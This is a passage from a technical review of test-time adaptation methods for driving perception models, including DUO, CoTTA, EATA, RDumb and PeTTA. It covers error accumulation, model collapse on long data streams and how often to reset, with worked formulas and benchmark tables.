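Test-time adaptation of detectors came a few years after these offline methods. For lidar, *Reg-TTA3D* (2024) focuses on box dimensions and positions, and uses confident boxes to correct less confident ones. If the confident boxes share a size error, this would spread it to the others. *MOS* (2024) combines saved versions of the adapting detector to suit each new batch. For cameras, *MonoTTA* (2024) and its successors adapt detectors that place 3D boxes from a single image, a task in which distance is the hardest quantity to estimate.

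Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Dual Uncertainty Optimization* (DUO), examined why entropy minimization works poorly for such detectors. (This is a different group from the one that developed PseudoCal.) On KITTI images with artificial noise, entropy minimization raised the scores of objects that already scored high but hardly changed low scores, so the detector still missed the low-scoring objects. With only two classes, object and background, it even pushes objects scoring below 0.5 further towards background.

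Detectors normally learn from labelled data with the focal loss, which reduces the influence of easy examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FL}} = -\alpha\,(1-p)^{\gamma}\, y \log p$$

With $\gamma = 2$, the factor $(1-p)^\gamma$ is 0.01 for a class probability of 0.9 and 0.36 for one of 0.4, so uncertain objects count far more. This loss needs the label $y$, which is unavailable on the road. Hu and colleagues replace it with an estimate calculated from the prediction itself:

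$$y_0 \approx \left(I + \gamma(1-\log p)\,pp^{\top} - \gamma \log p \cdot \text{diag}(p)\right)^{-1} p$$

The estimate assumes that the source model is already close to a good solution for the new images. If $\gamma$ is zero, $y_0$ equals $p$ and the loss becomes $-\alpha \sum p \log p$, which is ordinary entropy minimization. DUO's loss is therefore a version of entropy minimization that gives more weight to uncertain objects. It still does not use the true class, so a confident mistake is as hard to correct as it was with TENT.

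The detectors in this study estimate an object's distance in several ways at once, by predicting it directly and by calculating it from the geometry of points on the object. Each estimate comes with an uncertainty, and the final distance is an average that gives more weight to the more certain estimates. This weighting caused a problem when Hu and colleagues tried to adapt the detector by training it to reduce these uncertainties, just as TENT reduces entropy. The uncertainty of the direct estimate fell much faster than that of the others, since no geometric rule constrained it, and the average came to depend mostly on the direct estimate.

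Suppose the direct estimate is 30 m, the geometric one is 26 m, and each is weighted by the inverse of its uncertainty. With equal uncertainties, the result is 28 m. If the uncertainty of the direct estimate falls to a tenth of the geometric one's, the result moves to 29.6 m, although the image contains no new evidence that the car is farther away. Such a drop in uncertainty is like a class score that rises without becoming more accurate, except that it also changes the position of the box.

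DUO penalizes abrupt changes in surface direction between neighbouring pixels, except at visible edges, rather than reducing the uncertainties directly. It computes these directions from the estimated distances across the image and applies the penalty only to objects whose class is relatively certain. A car door, for instance, should come out smooth, but it can be just as smooth when placed 4 m too far away, so smoothness does not guarantee the right distance.

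Across 13 types of image corruption on KITTI, DUO improved the AP for cars by an average of 2.2 points over earlier test-time methods. In nuScenes experiments on shifts between day and night and between sun and rain, the average gain was 18%. These gains are in detection accuracy and don't show whether a confidence score of 0.8 is more trustworthy after adaptation than before.

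## Continual adaptation and its first safeguards, from 2022

In most of the tests so far, the model went back to its source weights before each new condition. A vehicle has no cue for doing so. Fog thins out over several kilometres, sunlight floods the camera at the end of a tunnel, and nothing in the recording marks where one condition ends and another begins. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, made continual test-time adaptation a task of its own, in which the model gets no signal that the conditions have changed. (This is a third group, separate from the ones behind TENT and Cal-SFDA.)

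One of their tests used the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C one after another, all at the highest severity. The table gives the classification error. CoTTA is their method.

| Method | Gaussian noise (1st) | Snow (8th) | JPEG compression (15th) | Average of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 73.0% | 39.5% | 41.2% | 46.4% |
| New statistics only | 42.1% | 34.9% | 41.2% | 35.4% |
| TENT | 37.2% | 58.4% | 90.4% | 60.9% |
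| CoTTA | 40.1% | 32.8% | 33.5% | 32.5% |

TENT began with the lowest error and ended close to the 99% expected from random guessing. Re-estimating the normalization statistics carries nothing over from one batch to the next, and it never did worse than the source model in these three columns. The increase in TENT's error therefore came from its accumulated entropy updates.

TENT did worse when the corruptions changed gradually. In another test, on CIFAR-10-C, each corruption rose from the lowest severity to the highest and fell again before the next one began. TENT's average error was 30.7%, compared with 24.8% for the source model and 10.4% for CoTTA. When the corruptions changed abruptly and every image had the highest severity, TENT's error was only 20.7%. The gradual sequence has nine severity steps per corruption instead of one, so the number of updates probably mattered more than the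 difficulty of the images.

Besides accumulating errors, a model can lose what it learned from the source data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Maharana and colleagues point out that this loss affects the properties engineers validated in the source model before deployment. As the weights drift, those test results apply less to the model in the car.

### CoTTA's averaged teacher

CoTTA keeps three copies of the network: the frozen source model, a teacher and a student. Each new batch goes through five steps.

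1. The teacher predicts the classes, and this prediction is the output.
2. If the source model has low confidence on the input, the teacher also predicts on several altered versions of it, and the average becomes the soft pseudo-label. Otherwise, the teacher's direct prediction serves as the label.
3. The student takes one gradient step towards that label.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.
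5. A random 1% or so of the student's weights return to their source values.

The teacher addresses error accumulation. TENT in effect trains a model on its own latest output, so one bad batch changes the next batch's training signal at once. CoTTA's teacher changes more slowly, because it is a running average of the student, as in self-training before deployment. If $\theta_0$ are the source weights, $\theta_i$ the student's weights after step $i$ and $\gamma$ the averaging factor, typically 0.999, the teacher's weights after $t$ steps are

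$$\phi_t = \gamma^t\,\theta_0 + (1-\gamma)\sum_{i=1}^{t}\gamma^{\,t-i}\,\theta_i$$

After $t$ steps, the source weights' direct share in the teacher is $0.999^t$. With one image per step, that share is 67% after 400 images, 20% after 1,600, and almost zero after 16,000. If an error shifts the student's weights and they stay shifted, the teacher's weights move halfway to them in 693 steps. Maharana and colleagues add that a rapid and severe change can make the teacher wrong from the start, and the student then reinforces the teacher's errors.

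### Averaging over altered images

Step 2 is meant to improve the labels when conditions are far from the source data. For classification, Wang and colleagues used 32 random versions of each image, varying in colour, position, blur and noise. For street scenes, they resized each image by seven factors between 0.5 and 2 and flipped it.

Suppose the teacher gives a sidewalk pixel a road probability of 0.60 in the original image and 0.40, 0.35 and 0.45 in three altered versions. The four probabilities average 0.45, so if road and sidewalk are the only classes, the label changes to sidewalk. Averaging corrects the error here because the error depends on details that the alterations change. If snow makes the sidewalk look like road at every size, the averaged label is still wrong.

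The method uses averaging only when the source model's confidence is low, which is a rough sign that the input is unfamiliar. Averaging on every input sometimes made predictions worse on familiar images. But if the source model is overconfident in bad weather, the method will not use averaging on some of the inputs that need it.

### Random restoration

The last step addresses forgetting, and the risk that a model damaged by hard images never recovers on easier ones. For a layer with weights $W$ and source weights $W_0$, it is

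$$W \leftarrow M \odot W_0 + (1-M)\odot W$$

where each entry of $M$ is 1 with probability $p = 0.01$ and 0 otherwise, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Each weight therefore returns to its source value once every 100 steps on average.

A simple calculation shows why this limits drift. Suppose every update pushes a weight by the same amount $\delta$ in the same direction. Without restoration, the weight is $t\delta$ away from its source value after $t$ steps. With restoration, its expected distance $d$ follows

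$$d_{t+1} = (1-p)(d_t + \delta), \qquad d_\infty = \frac{1-p}{p}\,\delta = 99\,\delta$$

The drift levels off however long the drive lasts. The random mask limits useful changes in the same way, because it doesn't separate correct updates from incorrect ones.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10-C, adding its parts one at a time. The last column shows how well the model performed after ten other corruptions.

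| Method | Average error | Error on brightness (11th) |
|---|---|---|
| New statistics only | 20.4% | 8.4% |
| TENT | 20.7% | 12.2% |
| Averaged teacher | 18.3% | 9.4% |
| + altered images | 17.4% | 9.4% |
| + random restoration | 16.2% | 7.5% |

Better labels lowered the model's average error, but on bright images its error was still a point higher than that of a model with only its statistics updated. Harmful updates had built up despite the averaging, and restoration removed most of their effect. Restoration also allows CoTTA to train all the network's weights, which had been harmful in experiments with TENT.

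The method is slow. In *Dance Across Shifts*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured its latency on CIFAR-100-C at 22 times that of the source model, compared with twice for TENT. At that ratio, a network that normally takes 50 milliseconds per image would take 1.1 seconds, during which a car at 60 miles per hour travels about 30 metres.

### EATA's two filters

EATA, also from 2022, keeps TENT's entropy loss and adapts only the scales and shifts of the normalization layers, but it restricts which inputs cause an update and how far the parameters can move. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe EATA and a successor, EATA-C, in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*.

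The entropy filter excludes uncertain predictions. An input $x$ with entropy $H(x)$ gets the weight

$$S_{\text{ent}}(x) = \begin{cases} \exp\big(H_0 - H(x)\big) & \text{if } H(x) < H_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $H_0$ is 0.4 times the maximum entropy for classification and 0.1 times that maximum for street scenes. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, the threshold is 0.29, which is the entropy of a prediction that gives one class 91% and another 9%. Among the inputs that pass, more confident ones get more weight. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, an image with an entropy of 0.1 gets 11 times the weight of one with an entropy of 2.5.

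The group based the entropy filter on an experiment in which they adapted a model to only the most certain or only the least certain images. The most certain images helped most, and adding very uncertain ones lowered accuracy. Under severe Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C, the filter raised accuracy from 33.4% to 49.6%.

The redundancy filter skips inputs whose predictions resemble those already used. EATA keeps a running average $m$ of the model's outputs on the inputs it has adapted to:

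$$m_t = 0.1\,\bar{y}_t + 0.9\,m_{t-1}$$

where $\bar{y}_t$ is the average output for the current batch. A new input causes an update only if the cosine similarity between its output and $m_{t-1}$ is below a limit, 0.05 for ImageNet and ACDC. Suppose the running average for a classifier of road users is 0.50 car, 0.30 truck, 0.18 bus and 0.02 motorcycle. A certain "car" has a similarity of 0.82 and the filter skips it, while a certain "motorcycle" has a similarity of 0.03 and passes.

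Skipping similar images saves computation and keeps a long line of cars from dominating the updates, which matters when a camera's frames resemble one another. In the Gaussian noise test, it cut the number of images used from 37,636 to 28,168 out of 50,000, while accuracy changed little, from 49.6% to 50.4%. However, an object wrongly classified as a motorcycle passes the filter as easily as a real motorcycle.

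### A penalty on moving important weights

Against forgetting, EATA adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = S(x)\,H(x) + \beta \sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{0})^2$$

where $S(x)$ combines the two filters, $\theta_i^0$ is the source value of parameter $\theta_i$, and $\omega_i$ measures how important the parameter is in the original conditions. To estimate the importance, EATA takes $Q$ unlabelled images from those conditions, gives each the source model's own prediction $\hat{y}_q$ as a hard label, and averages the squared gradients of the cross-entropy $\ell$:

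$$\omega_i = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left(\frac{\partial\,\ell(x_q,\hat{y}_q)}{\partial \theta_i^{0}}\right)^2$$

This happens once, before adaptation starts. Tan and colleagues used 2,000 images for ImageNet and 20 for Cityscapes-to-ACDC.

EATA's penalty pulls each parameter back toward its source value. If the entropy loss has a constant gradient of magnitude $g$, the parameter settles where the two balance, at a distance $d = g/(2\beta\omega_i)$ from its source value. A parameter with a hundredth of the importance $\omega_i$ can therefore move a hundred times as far, whereas CoTTA's restoration treats all weights alike. EATA's importance values come from familiar conditions, so they protect accuracy in clear weather but contain no information about which parameters matter at night.

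On ImageNet-C, without resetting the model between corruption types, TENT's accuracy on both clean and corrupted images had collapsed after three types. EATA's accuracy on clean images stayed close to the source model's throughout.

### SAR

SAR, which several of EATA's developers introduced in 2023, also filters out unreliable inputs but changes the way it minimizes entropy. It looks for parameters at which the entropy stays low even after a small disturbance $\epsilon$:

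$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} H(x;\theta+\epsilon)$$

A single noisy update should then do less harm. Tan and colleagues ran a vision transformer through all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions without a restart and measured an average accuracy of 39.8% for the source model, 58.2% with SAR and 62.6% with EATA. SAR also needed more than twice as many gradient calculations as EATA. A flat region of low entropy can still be the trivial solution.

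### Ten rounds of bad weather

Wang and colleagues also designed the standard driving test. A SegFormer-B5 trained on Cityscapes receives 400 ACDC images each of fog, night, rain and snow, and the sequence repeats ten times. Its predictions are made and scored as the images arrive. The next table gives the mIoU for the first and tenth rounds, from the later comparison by Tan and colleagues.

| Method | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Average of ten rounds |
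|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 69.1 | 40.3 | 59.7 | 57.8 | 56.7 |
| New statistics only | 62.3 | 38.0 | 54.6 | 53.0 | 52.0 |
| TENT | 69.0 → 62.5 | 40.2 → 30.4 | 60.0 → 52.6 | 57.3 → 48.7 | 52.7 |
| CoTTA | 70.9 → 70.8 | 41.1 → 40.5 | 62.4 → 62.6 | 59.7 → 59.7 | 58.4 |
| EATA | 69.1 → 67.9 | 40.5 → 42.8 | 59.8 → 57.7 | 58.1 → 56.3 | 57.0 |
| EATA-C | 71.0 → 72.0 | 44.3 → 48.7 | 63.1 → 64.3 | 61.1 → 64.1 | 61.6 |

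TENT performed about as well as the source model in the first round but was eight points below it in the tenth. It declined most at night, when the source model makes the most errors and adaptation therefore has more incorrect predictions to reinforce.

CoTTA's score changed little after the first round, as the calculation for random restoration would suggest. At night, its final score was only 0.2 points above the source model's.

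EATA averaged 57.0, but its score over the four conditions rose from 56.9 in the first round to about 57.5 in the fourth, then fell to 56.2 in the tenth, below the source model. Its score kept improving at night but got worse in the other three conditions.

EATA-C was the only method in the table that improved clearly over the ten rounds. It replaces most of the entropy objective with training for agreement between the full network and a thinned-out copy. The group ran it on ACDC without EATA's filters, so its lead is not evidence that the filters help.

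### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later studies mostly stop after three rounds, which makes unstable methods look better. TENT averages 55.7 over three rounds, only one point below the source model, but 52.7 over ten. For a fairer comparison, the next table includes only the first three rounds of EATA-C.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 3 | Average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
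| CoTTA (2022) | 58.6 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| EATA-C (2024) | 59.9 | 61.4 | 60.7 |
| SVDP (2024) | 61.1 | 61.4 | 61.3 |
| CoTICA (2025) | 62.4 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| Dynamic Style Bridging (2026) | 61.7 | 62.1 | 61.9 |

CoTICA, from Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts*, builds on CoTTA's teacher and student. CoTTA uses one confidence threshold to decide when to average over altered images, although the weather affects classes differently. At night, for instance, a model may mistake the sky under streetlights for trees. CoTICA sets a threshold for each class in each image:

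$$\tau_c = 0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1\,q_c$$

where $q_c$ is roughly the confidence that the top 20% of the pixels predicted as class $c$ exceed. If $q_c$ is 0.60, the threshold is 0.95, and if it is 1.00, the threshold is 0.99. Pixels below the threshold get the average over 14 altered versions as their label. The loss also gives more weight to classes with low average confidence. Most of the improvement came in fog, rain and snow. At night, CoTICA scored 44.4 in the third round, compared with 46.1 for EATA-C.

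Dynamic Style Bridging, the method of Zhu and colleagues, adds training examples whose labels do not depend on the model's predictions. Before deployment, an image generator produces pictures of each class. During adaptation, the method gives these pictures $x^K$ the look of the current input $x^t$ by combining the amplitudes $\mathcal{A}$ of one image's frequencies with the phases $\mathcal{P}$ of the other's:

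$$\tilde{x}^{K} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big[\mathcal{A}(x^t),\,\mathcal{P}(x^K)\big]$$

The phases preserve most of the shapes, so the known label still applies. On ImageNet-C, adding the pictures lowered the average error from 50.0% to 47.4%, and adapting their appearance and features lowered it further to 44.1%. The model also trains on its own pseudo-labels, so the true labels counteract errors but don't eliminate them. On CIFAR-100-C, the method took nine times as long as the source model and needed 19.9 GB of memory instead of 2.1 GB.

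A method's average score can be high even if its performance declines over time. Lee and colleagues tested methods over ten rounds of Cityscapes images with artificial brightness, fog, frost and snow, including DAT, a 2024 method that updates a small selection of weights. The table gives the mIoU.

| Method | Brightness, rounds 1 and 10 | Fog, rounds 1 and 10 | Average, all conditions and rounds |
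|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 75.7 | 67.3 | 53.6 |
| CoTTA | 78.1 → 78.0 | 70.4 → 70.4 | 55.5 |
| DAT | 78.5 → 72.0 | 73.5 → 66.4 | 59.6 |
| SVDP | 78.3 → 72.9 | 72.9 → 66.9 | 59.9 |
| CoTICA | 79.2 → 77.6 | 73.9 → 72.2 | 60.3 |

DAT and SVDP averaged four points higher than CoTTA because of their large gains in frost and snow, but both ended below the source model in brightness and fog, the conditions it handled best. A three-round test would have shown much less of this shortfall.

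### Whether errors still accumulate

The results support the claim that these safeguards slow error accumulation and can stop it under some conditions, which is weaker than the protection their developers describe. EATA's decline on ACDC and CoTTA's results on ImageNet-C are counterexamples to the stronger claim. The next table gives a vision transformer's accuracy with a restart before each corruption and in one continuous run.

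| Corruption | Source model | CoTTA, restarted | CoTTA, continuous | EATA, restarted | EATA, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise (2nd) | 17.6% | 46.8% | 58.8% | 51.3% | 55.6% |
| Brightness (11th) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 57.7% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Contrast (12th) | 45.5% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 66.7% | 65.5% |

Early in the run, what CoTTA had learned from one kind of noise helped with the next. By the eleventh corruption, it performed well below the source model, while EATA had lost almost nothing. On ACDC, however, CoTTA held steady and EATA declined. CoTTA's failure on the corruptions may be partly due to its settings, since Tan and colleagues chose a confidence threshold of 0.1, so low that CoTTA apparently never averaged over altered images. But a vehicle has no labels for checking whether a threshold is wrong.

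EATA's entropy filter lets confident errors through, as confidence thresholds do in self-training. Suppose a model makes 800 confident predictions, of which 100 are wrong, and 200 uncertain ones, of which 120 are wrong. Filtering out the uncertain predictions lowers the share of errors in the training signal from 22% to 12.5%, but EATA then gives more weight to the most confident of the 100 remaining errors.

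The filter also becomes less strict as the model adapts, because it compares the current model's entropy with a fixed threshold. If the model gives a sidewalk pixel a probability of 0.90 for road and 0.10 for sidewalk, the entropy is 0.33, which is above the street-scene threshold of 0.29, so the filter excludes the pixel. Once updates on similar surfaces raise the road probability to 0.92, the entropy falls to 0.28 and the filter accepts the same error. This may be why EATA improved for four rounds before it declined, although Tan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

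A weak source model also shows the limits of CoTTA's safeguards. Lee and colleagues started from a model trained on GTA5 instead of Cityscapes, which scored 37.7 mIoU on ACDC without adaptation. With CoTTA, it scored 36.6 in the first round, 35.7 in the second and 35.1 in the third. CoTTA's teacher starts as the source model, and restoration returns weights to that model's values, so neither can supply correct labels that the source model lacks. CoTICA stayed above the source model but also fell slightly, from 39.9 to 39.4.

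### A short drive, repeated

At ten frames a second, the 1,600 images in one ACDC round would amount to 2 minutes and 40 seconds of driving. Ten rounds would last about 27 minutes, but they repeat the same images, so by the tenth round a model has already adapted to each one nine times. EATA-C's rise from 44.3 to 48.7 at night may therefore partly reflect repeated adaptation to the same 400 night images, and the table cannot show how it would perform on other night scenes. Tests on much longer streams followed from 2023 onward.

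The order is also the same in every round. Maharana and colleagues warn that methods can benefit from this predictable sequence, and that real changes often happen together, for example in the scene, weather and sensor. EATA's settings also differ between datasets, with a similarity limit of 0.4 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ACDC.

Gains were smaller when the frames came in driving order. Lee and colleagues tested a DeepLabV3 network on SHIFT, a synthetic dataset with continuous sequences in which day turns to night and clear weather to fog or rain. The unadapted source model averaged 49.4 mIoU, compared with 50.8 for CoTTA and 51.3 for CoTICA. In the transition to fog, CoTTA scored 44.4 and the source model 44.2.

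## Collapse on long streams and the case for resetting, from 2023

A camera that records ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. The ten rounds of ACDC contain only 16,000 images, too few to show whether a method will stay stable over a working day. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a test that runs for millions of images. Most of the adaptation methods collapsed, and a model that was reset to its source weights at fixed intervals matched or beat the rest.

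### A benchmark of slowly changing corruptions

Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC) consists of ImageNet photographs altered with the corruption types of ImageNet-C. Each image has two corruptions at once, with severities from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. The first corruption fades as the second grows, much as fog might give way to rain, and then a third replaces the second.

Harder images can speed up a model's decline, so Press and colleagues kept the difficulty constant within each run. They measured the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 on 5,000 images for every combination of corruptions and severities, which meant classifying more than 463 million images. Each run then moves through combinations on which this model has about the same accuracy, which is 34% on the easy level, 17% on the medium one and 2% on the hard one. Each level has nine runs, which combine three speeds of change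 with three orders of corruptions.

A run has 7.5 million images, or 208 hours of video at ten frames a second. The longest commonly used test before it has 750,000 images and runs through all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions in a row. The table gives the average accuracy over whole runs.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
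| TENT | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA without its weight penalty | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Of the seven published methods that train on their own predictions (three are not in the table), six averaged below the source model on the medium and hard levels, and five did so on the easy level too. Re-estimating the normalization statistics alone beat all six.

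Some of these failures did not appear on the shorter test, where CoTTA averaged 34.0% and EATA without its penalty averaged 43.8%, compared with 18.0% for the source model. CoTTA's random restoration should have limited its drift, but in these experiments it restored only 0.1% of the weights per step. By the earlier calculation, this allows about ten times as much drift as restoring 1%.

RDumb uses EATA's entropy loss and filters but drops the penalty on changing important weights. After every 1,000 batches of 64 images, it resets all the adapted parameters to their source values. This works because adaptation is quick. Without resets, accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, and then fell more slowly than it had risen.

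The comparison may be slightly unfair to EATA. Its penalty is meant to use images from the original conditions, but Press and colleagues estimated the weights' importance from the first 2,000 images of the corrupted stream. EATA did much worse with a vision transformer, averaging 38.5% on the medium level, compared with 42.0% for the source model and 50.2% for RDumb. Making the penalty 50% stronger lowered EATA's accuracy to 27.8%. Resetting does not always prevent a loss of accuracy either. On the hard level, one of the other transformers scored 9.3% without adaptation and 8.0% with RDumb.

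### Why adaptation first helps and then harms

In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause of collapse by running TENT on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 updates and tracking the features the network computes for each image just before assigning a class. In a trained network, images of the same class have similar features, which cluster around an average for that class.

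At first, TENT drew the features of corrupted images into tighter clusters that stayed near the averages of the training classes. The last layer, which TENT leaves unchanged, then classified more of the images correctly. Later the clusters moved away from those averages and accuracy fell. In this second phase, the correlation between the change in distance and the change in accuracy was −0.79. The clusters tightened in both phases, in more than 98% of cases. Tight clusters usually go with confident, low-entropy predictions, so low entropy is unlikely to reveal which phase a model is in.

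The same study found that entropy minimization can improve accuracy even when all the initial predictions are wrong, which complicates the idea that it works because correct predictions outweigh wrong ones. Using images with moderate noise, the researchers removed every image that the source model had classified correctly, 45% of the set, and adapted to the rest. Accuracy on separate test images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 with the full set. It rose by 7.9 points even after they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses. Early on, TENT seems to correct something that all the images share, such as the effect of noise on their features, whether or not the individual predictions are right. This explains why adaptation can start well on a weak source model, but confident errors can still do harm later.

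*RDumb* includes a small example of how adaptation can first help and then harm. A network with one normalization layer and one linear layer separates two classes of points in a plane. The corruption adds noise almost at right angles to the direction that separates the classes. When the variance of this noise was 4, TENT found an accurate solution and stayed there. When it was 25, TENT reached the accurate solution but then moved on to one with lower entropy and low accuracy, because the network could make more confident predictions from the widely scattered noise than from the real difference between the classes. In a real network on CCC, the adapted parameters grew noticeably only after accuracy had collapsed. Press and colleagues conclude that limiting the size of the weights is not enough to prevent collapse.

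### One class absorbs another

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, trace collapse to wrong pseudo-labels. Their simplest model has two classes and a single measurement $x$ for each object. In their simulation, the class means are $\mu_0 = 0$ and $\mu_1 = 2$, and both variances are 1. The classifier keeps an estimated mean and variance for each class and assigns each new object to the class that fits it better. It then moves that class's estimates slightly towards the new data, just as a teacher's weights follow the student's.

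Let $p_0$ be the true share of class 0, $\hat{p}_0$ the share of objects that the model labels as class 0, and $\epsilon$ the share of those labels that are wrong. The analysis assumes that errors go only one way, from class 1 to class 0. The correct "0" labels then cover exactly the real class 0 objects, so $p_0 = (1-\epsilon)\,\hat{p}_0$ and

$$\hat{p}_0 = \frac{p_0}{1-\epsilon}$$

The objects labelled 0 have an average measurement of $(1-\epsilon)\mu_0 + \epsilon\mu_1$, and the estimated mean of class 0 moves towards this value. The next table shows both quantities when the two classes are equally common.

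| Wrong share of "0" labels | Objects labelled 0 | Average measurement of these objects |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.0 |
| 10% | 56% | 0.2 |
| 20% | 63% | 0.4 |
| 30% | 71% | 0.6 |
| 40% | 83% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 100% | 1.0 |

Suppose the estimated mean of class 0 has reached 0.4. If the estimated variances are still equal, the class boundary lies halfway between the two means, so it has moved from 1.0 to 1.2. Now 21% of class 1 objects fall on the wrong side, up from 16%. Their wrong labels pull the estimated mean of class 0 further towards class 1, which moves the boundary again.

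Hoang and colleagues show that the mean keeps moving towards class 1 as long as

$$\epsilon_t > 1 - \frac{d_{t-1}}{|\mu_0 - \mu_1|}$$

where $d_{t-1}$ is the distance that remains between the estimated mean of class 0 and $\mu_1$. At 0.4, the remaining distance is 1.6, so more than 20% of the "0" labels have to be wrong. A constant error share of 20% would therefore shift the mean to 0.4 and leave it there. Collapse requires the error share to keep growing, and the moving boundary can cause that growth. In the end, every object gets the label 0, and the estimated class 0 covers all the data, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2.

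In the simulation, the group switched 10% of the correct class 1 labels to class 0 at every step, and the classifier ended up assigning class 1 examples to class 0. Without the switching, it stayed accurate. Because the group introduced the errors deliberately, the simulation shows how collapse proceeds once errors favor one class, but not how often that happens in real conditions.

Classes with similar features are at greater risk. After collapsing, one real ten-class network labelled almost every animal as a deer and the vehicles as airplanes. In street scenes, the pairs most likely to be confused would be road and sidewalk, or truck and bus.

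### Conditions that return every day

To test real networks, Hoang and colleagues ran each model through the same 15 corruptions 20 times, with images of the same class tending to arrive together. They give the example of a surveillance camera that records the same changes of light every day. A commuter's car also repeatedly passes through the same tunnels and drives in the same dusk, and a stretch of motorway may show hundreds of cars and no pedestrians. The test is simpler than commuting because the images themselves repeat. It is also harsher in one way, because its batches are more one-sided than a segmentation model's would be, since a street image usually contains several classes.

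The table gives the error on the first and last visits.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5% | 82.0% |
| CoTTA | 82.2% → 89.3% | 98.6% → 99.7% |
| EATA | 81.6% → 89.4% | 60.4% → 99.0% |
| RoTTA | 24.6% → 70.3% | 68.3% → 99.6% |
| ROID | 72.7% → 72.7% | 62.7% → 62.5% |
| RDumb | 31.1% → 32.4% | 72.2% → 73.1% |
| PeTTA | 24.3% → 23.0% | 65.3% → 60.2% |

CoTTA and EATA failed on CIFAR-10-C from the first visit, probably because batches with few classes distort the normalization statistics, an effect Gong and colleagues had already found. RoTTA is a clearer case of error accumulation. It started well because it keeps a small memory with a balanced mix of classes, but on the seventh visit its error passed that of the source model, which a test with a single pass through the corruptions would not have shown.

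ROID, which keeps blending the source weights into the adapted model, maintained steady performance without any resets. PeTTA, Hoang and colleagues' method, tracks how far the average features of each class have moved from their source values. As these averages drift, it slows the teacher's updates and strengthens the pull towards the source model. Hoang and colleagues say that constraints of this kind cannot guarantee that errors will stop accumulating.

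### The stream that did not collapse

In August 2026, Guha Majumdar and Saha found no sign of collapse with TENT, EATA or new statistics alone on a stream of 256 batches. The stream presented six CIFAR-10-C corruptions at full severity, in blocks of 32 batches, then repeated the first two. When Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, TENT's accuracy on it was 76.4%, up from 74.4% the first time. Its accuracy on motion blur barely changed, from 86.5% to 86.7%.

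One reason for the different result is that the study's test was much shorter. A CCC run contains about 117,000 batches, over 450 times the study's 256. Even with 200 images per batch, as in the study's main experiment, 256 batches would hold 51,200 images, or about 85 minutes of video. In the *RDumb* experiments, accuracy peaked after about 200 updates and then declined slowly, so a test of 256 updates might end before any decline was visible.

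Step size is a less likely explanation. In the two-class model, larger steps move the class estimates faster, so they should bring on collapse sooner. The August study used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001, which usually moves each parameter by roughly that much per update, even if its gradient is small. For TENT on CCC, Press and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent with a rate of 0.00025, so a small gradient produced a much smaller step. The August study therefore probably took larger steps, but so few that a parameter could move by only about 0.26 in total.

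The number of classes seems to matter more. Press and colleagues also ran TENT on shuffled CIFAR-10-C images at full severity and saw no collapse after 100 million images, equal to 116 days of video. With ten equally common classes, a batch of 200 contains about 20 images of each, and their updates pull the shared parameters in different directions. A batch of 64 ImageNet images covers at most 64 of the 1,000 classes.

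A model with few classes can still decline if those classes arrive unevenly, as RoTTA did on the same ten classes. TENT can also do worse than the source model when there are few classes. Its average error was six points higher in the gradual CIFAR-10-C test by Wang, Fink and colleagues. A street segmentation model with 19 classes is closer to CIFAR-10 than to ImageNet in number of classes, but its frames arrive in driving order, not shuffled.

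### How often to reset

Every reset discards useful adaptation along with the errors. Suppose adaptation adds $g = 10$ percentage points of accuracy, building up evenly over $m = 200$ updates, while accumulating errors remove $r = 0.002$ points per update. With a reset every $T$ updates, the average loss compared with full, error-free adaptation is

$$L(T) = \frac{gm}{2T} + \frac{rT}{2}$$

The first term is the loss from readapting, and the second is the loss from accumulated errors. The total loss is smallest at $T^* = \sqrt{gm/r}$, which here is 1,000 updates. The values of $g$ and $r$ are invented, but they roughly reproduce the accuracies that Press and colleagues measured when they chose RDumb's interval on a separate set of corruptions.

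| Updates between resets | Cost of readapting | Cost of accumulated errors | Total cost | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 44.4% |
| 500 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 46.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 46.7% |
| 1,500 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 46.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 46.4% |

If errors build up four times as fast, the best interval between resets is half as long. A vehicle has no labels with which to measure that rate, and errors may not build up evenly. After a sudden collapse, a late reset does far more harm than this formula implies.

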